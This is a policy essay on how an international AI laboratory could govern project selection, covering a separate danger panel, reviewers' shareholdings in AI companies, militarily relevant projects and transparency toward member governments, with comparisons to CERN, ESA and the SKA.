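A telescope committee can judge a proposal on scientific merit alone, but a successful AI project may produce something that others can use to do harm. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and its partners used the model to repair flaws before the public release. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model appeared. The timing suggests that AI caused much of the rise but does not prove it. Finding these flaws helped defenders, but a criminal with the same ability could have exploited them.

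A separate panel could assess a project's dangers and have the power to pause it, while the scientific committee scored its scientific merit. This separation would stop a high scientific score from hiding a serious risk. The panel would also have to review projects while they ran, because nobody can reliably predict from a proposal what a model will be able to do.

If the panel vetoed project B in the invented laboratory, the next best choice would be E, and the total score would fall from 32 to 28. E is State 3's favourite, so State 3 would have a reason to encourage alarm about B. The panel might also become too cautious, because its members would take the blame for an accident but get no credit for a useful project that went ahead.

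Money could push in the opposite direction. The Centre for Future Generations suggests the laboratory could sell answers from the models it judged too dangerous to release, and the income could exceed what the research programmes need. The people deciding whether a model is safe to offer would then know how much the laboratory could earn from it. At least the panel's budget should not depend on those sales.

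### Reviewers with shares in rival companies

Many of the people best able to judge a proposal to train a very large model work for companies that build such models. Juijn and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google DeepMind was offering leading researchers millions of dollars in shares to join, and that universities could not provide enough computing time to keep them. The UN's scientific panel already includes two people who work for AI developers.

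Shares in AI companies are a harder problem than the conflicts of interest found in astronomy. An astronomer may want a friend's instrument to win, but will not usually gain or lose money from the result. A reviewer who holds shares in an AI company could lose money if the laboratory released a free competitor to its product, and could gain if the laboratory chose a line of research that needed the company's models. A reviewer who left one company for another would still have a conflict of interest, but with reason to favour a different company.

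The laboratory could let company experts submit evidence and answer questions but leave the scoring to people with no financial interest. ESA did something similar over JUICE. The drawback would be greater in AI, because excluding everyone with a stake might leave few people who had trained a large model. People with a stake might also be the better judges, as they seem to be in American medical research.

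The laboratory could instead pay a small group of experts to leave industry for a few years, sell their shares and accept a waiting period before going back. This would keep their knowledge in the committee, but it would be expensive, and their knowledge would age quickly in a field where the leading model changes every couple of months. They might also be reluctant to offend a future employer. A public register of interests is much cheaper and would be worth having in any case, but it would only disclose conflicts, not remove them.

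### Choices with military weight

The hardest case to plan for is a project that matters to a member's armed forces. CERN could exclude military work in its treaty because a collider has no obvious military use, but such a ban would be difficult to apply to general-purpose AI. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of research on AI for cybersecurity, which others could use for attacks. A laboratory that refused such projects would also give up much of the defensive benefit that might persuade governments to join.

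Suppose experts ranked a project on finding software flaws ninth out of ten, but two large members considered it vital to their defence. Those members would be unlikely to accept the ranking just because the committee had followed the correct procedure. They might do the work at home and withhold money, data or people from the laboratory. Weaker states might worry about paying for a tool that an ally could use without consulting them.

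The laboratory could borrow from ESA's optional programmes and leave mainly military projects to a separate programme, funded only by the states that chose to join it. Scientists would advise on whether a project would work and how dangerous the result might be, and the participating governments would decide whether they wanted it. This follows Weinberg's division fairly closely, and it would keep the main committee out of disputes it could not win.

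The separate programme would have major drawbacks. It would create a group of members who knew more than the rest, and its projects would compete with open research for the same skilled staff. Governments would argue about which projects belonged in it, since a model trained for medicine might have military uses. If the danger panel could move a project between programmes, its safety decisions would also change who could vote on that project. Requiring at least two-thirds of all members to approve any such move would make abuse harder, but it would also slow the response to a real danger.

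### What governments would need to know

Delegates can accept a ranking they would not have chosen if they understand how the experts reached it and what it means for their country. To explain the decision at home, they need more than a list of winners but much less than access to every discussion.

| What governments would need to know | How they could learn it |
|---|---|
| How far apart the proposals were, and where the experts disagreed | A written report after the closed session, with scores and minority views but no names |
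| What would continue after a refusal, and what it would cost | A presentation by the management, with delegates observing |
| Any computing time the director had reassigned | Notice to all members within a few days |
| Which projects were secret, and why | A summary by cleared reviewers, which cleared delegates could check |
| Signs that a model had dangerous abilities | An immediate report to every member at the same time |
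| Reviewers' employers and shares | A public register |
| Where the money and jobs had gone | Yearly figures for each country |

CERN's scientific delegates leave before the closed assessment, which is a good starting point for an AI laboratory. Observers need not do much harm, since the SKA's site committee had them and reported no outside pressure. The committee's advice failed later, when the project's members put a new question to a second group. Letting only the original committee answer follow-up questions about its ranking would address that problem more directly than banning observers.

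Too many observers would be a problem for secret work. If every country that the Centre for Future Generations names as a possible founder joined, there would be 33 members, and a delegate and an adviser from each would add 66 people to the room. For the upper tier, the members could choose three or four cleared observers to attend on behalf of all of them. These observers would report whether the committee had followed its rules and whether the summary sent to the other governments was fair. A government that already suspected its partners might not trust them.

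Closed sessions would let reviewers criticise a project without worrying about who sponsored it. An AI laboratory could require minutes as full as those of CERN's committee on LEP for every list, and require the council to give written reasons when it refused a list. Governments might still ask for more, as some of CERN's members have done over the next collider. The management should collect such requests before the committee meets, so that governments do not use a late question to reopen the ranking.

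Reviewers with security clearance would matter most to small states. A large member probably has its own experts who can judge a secret project, but a small one may have nobody with both the knowledge and the clearance. It could nominate a scientist from another country to brief its delegates, if that scientist's government agreed. Without such help, a small state's formally equal vote on a secret programme would mean little if it could not judge the programme.
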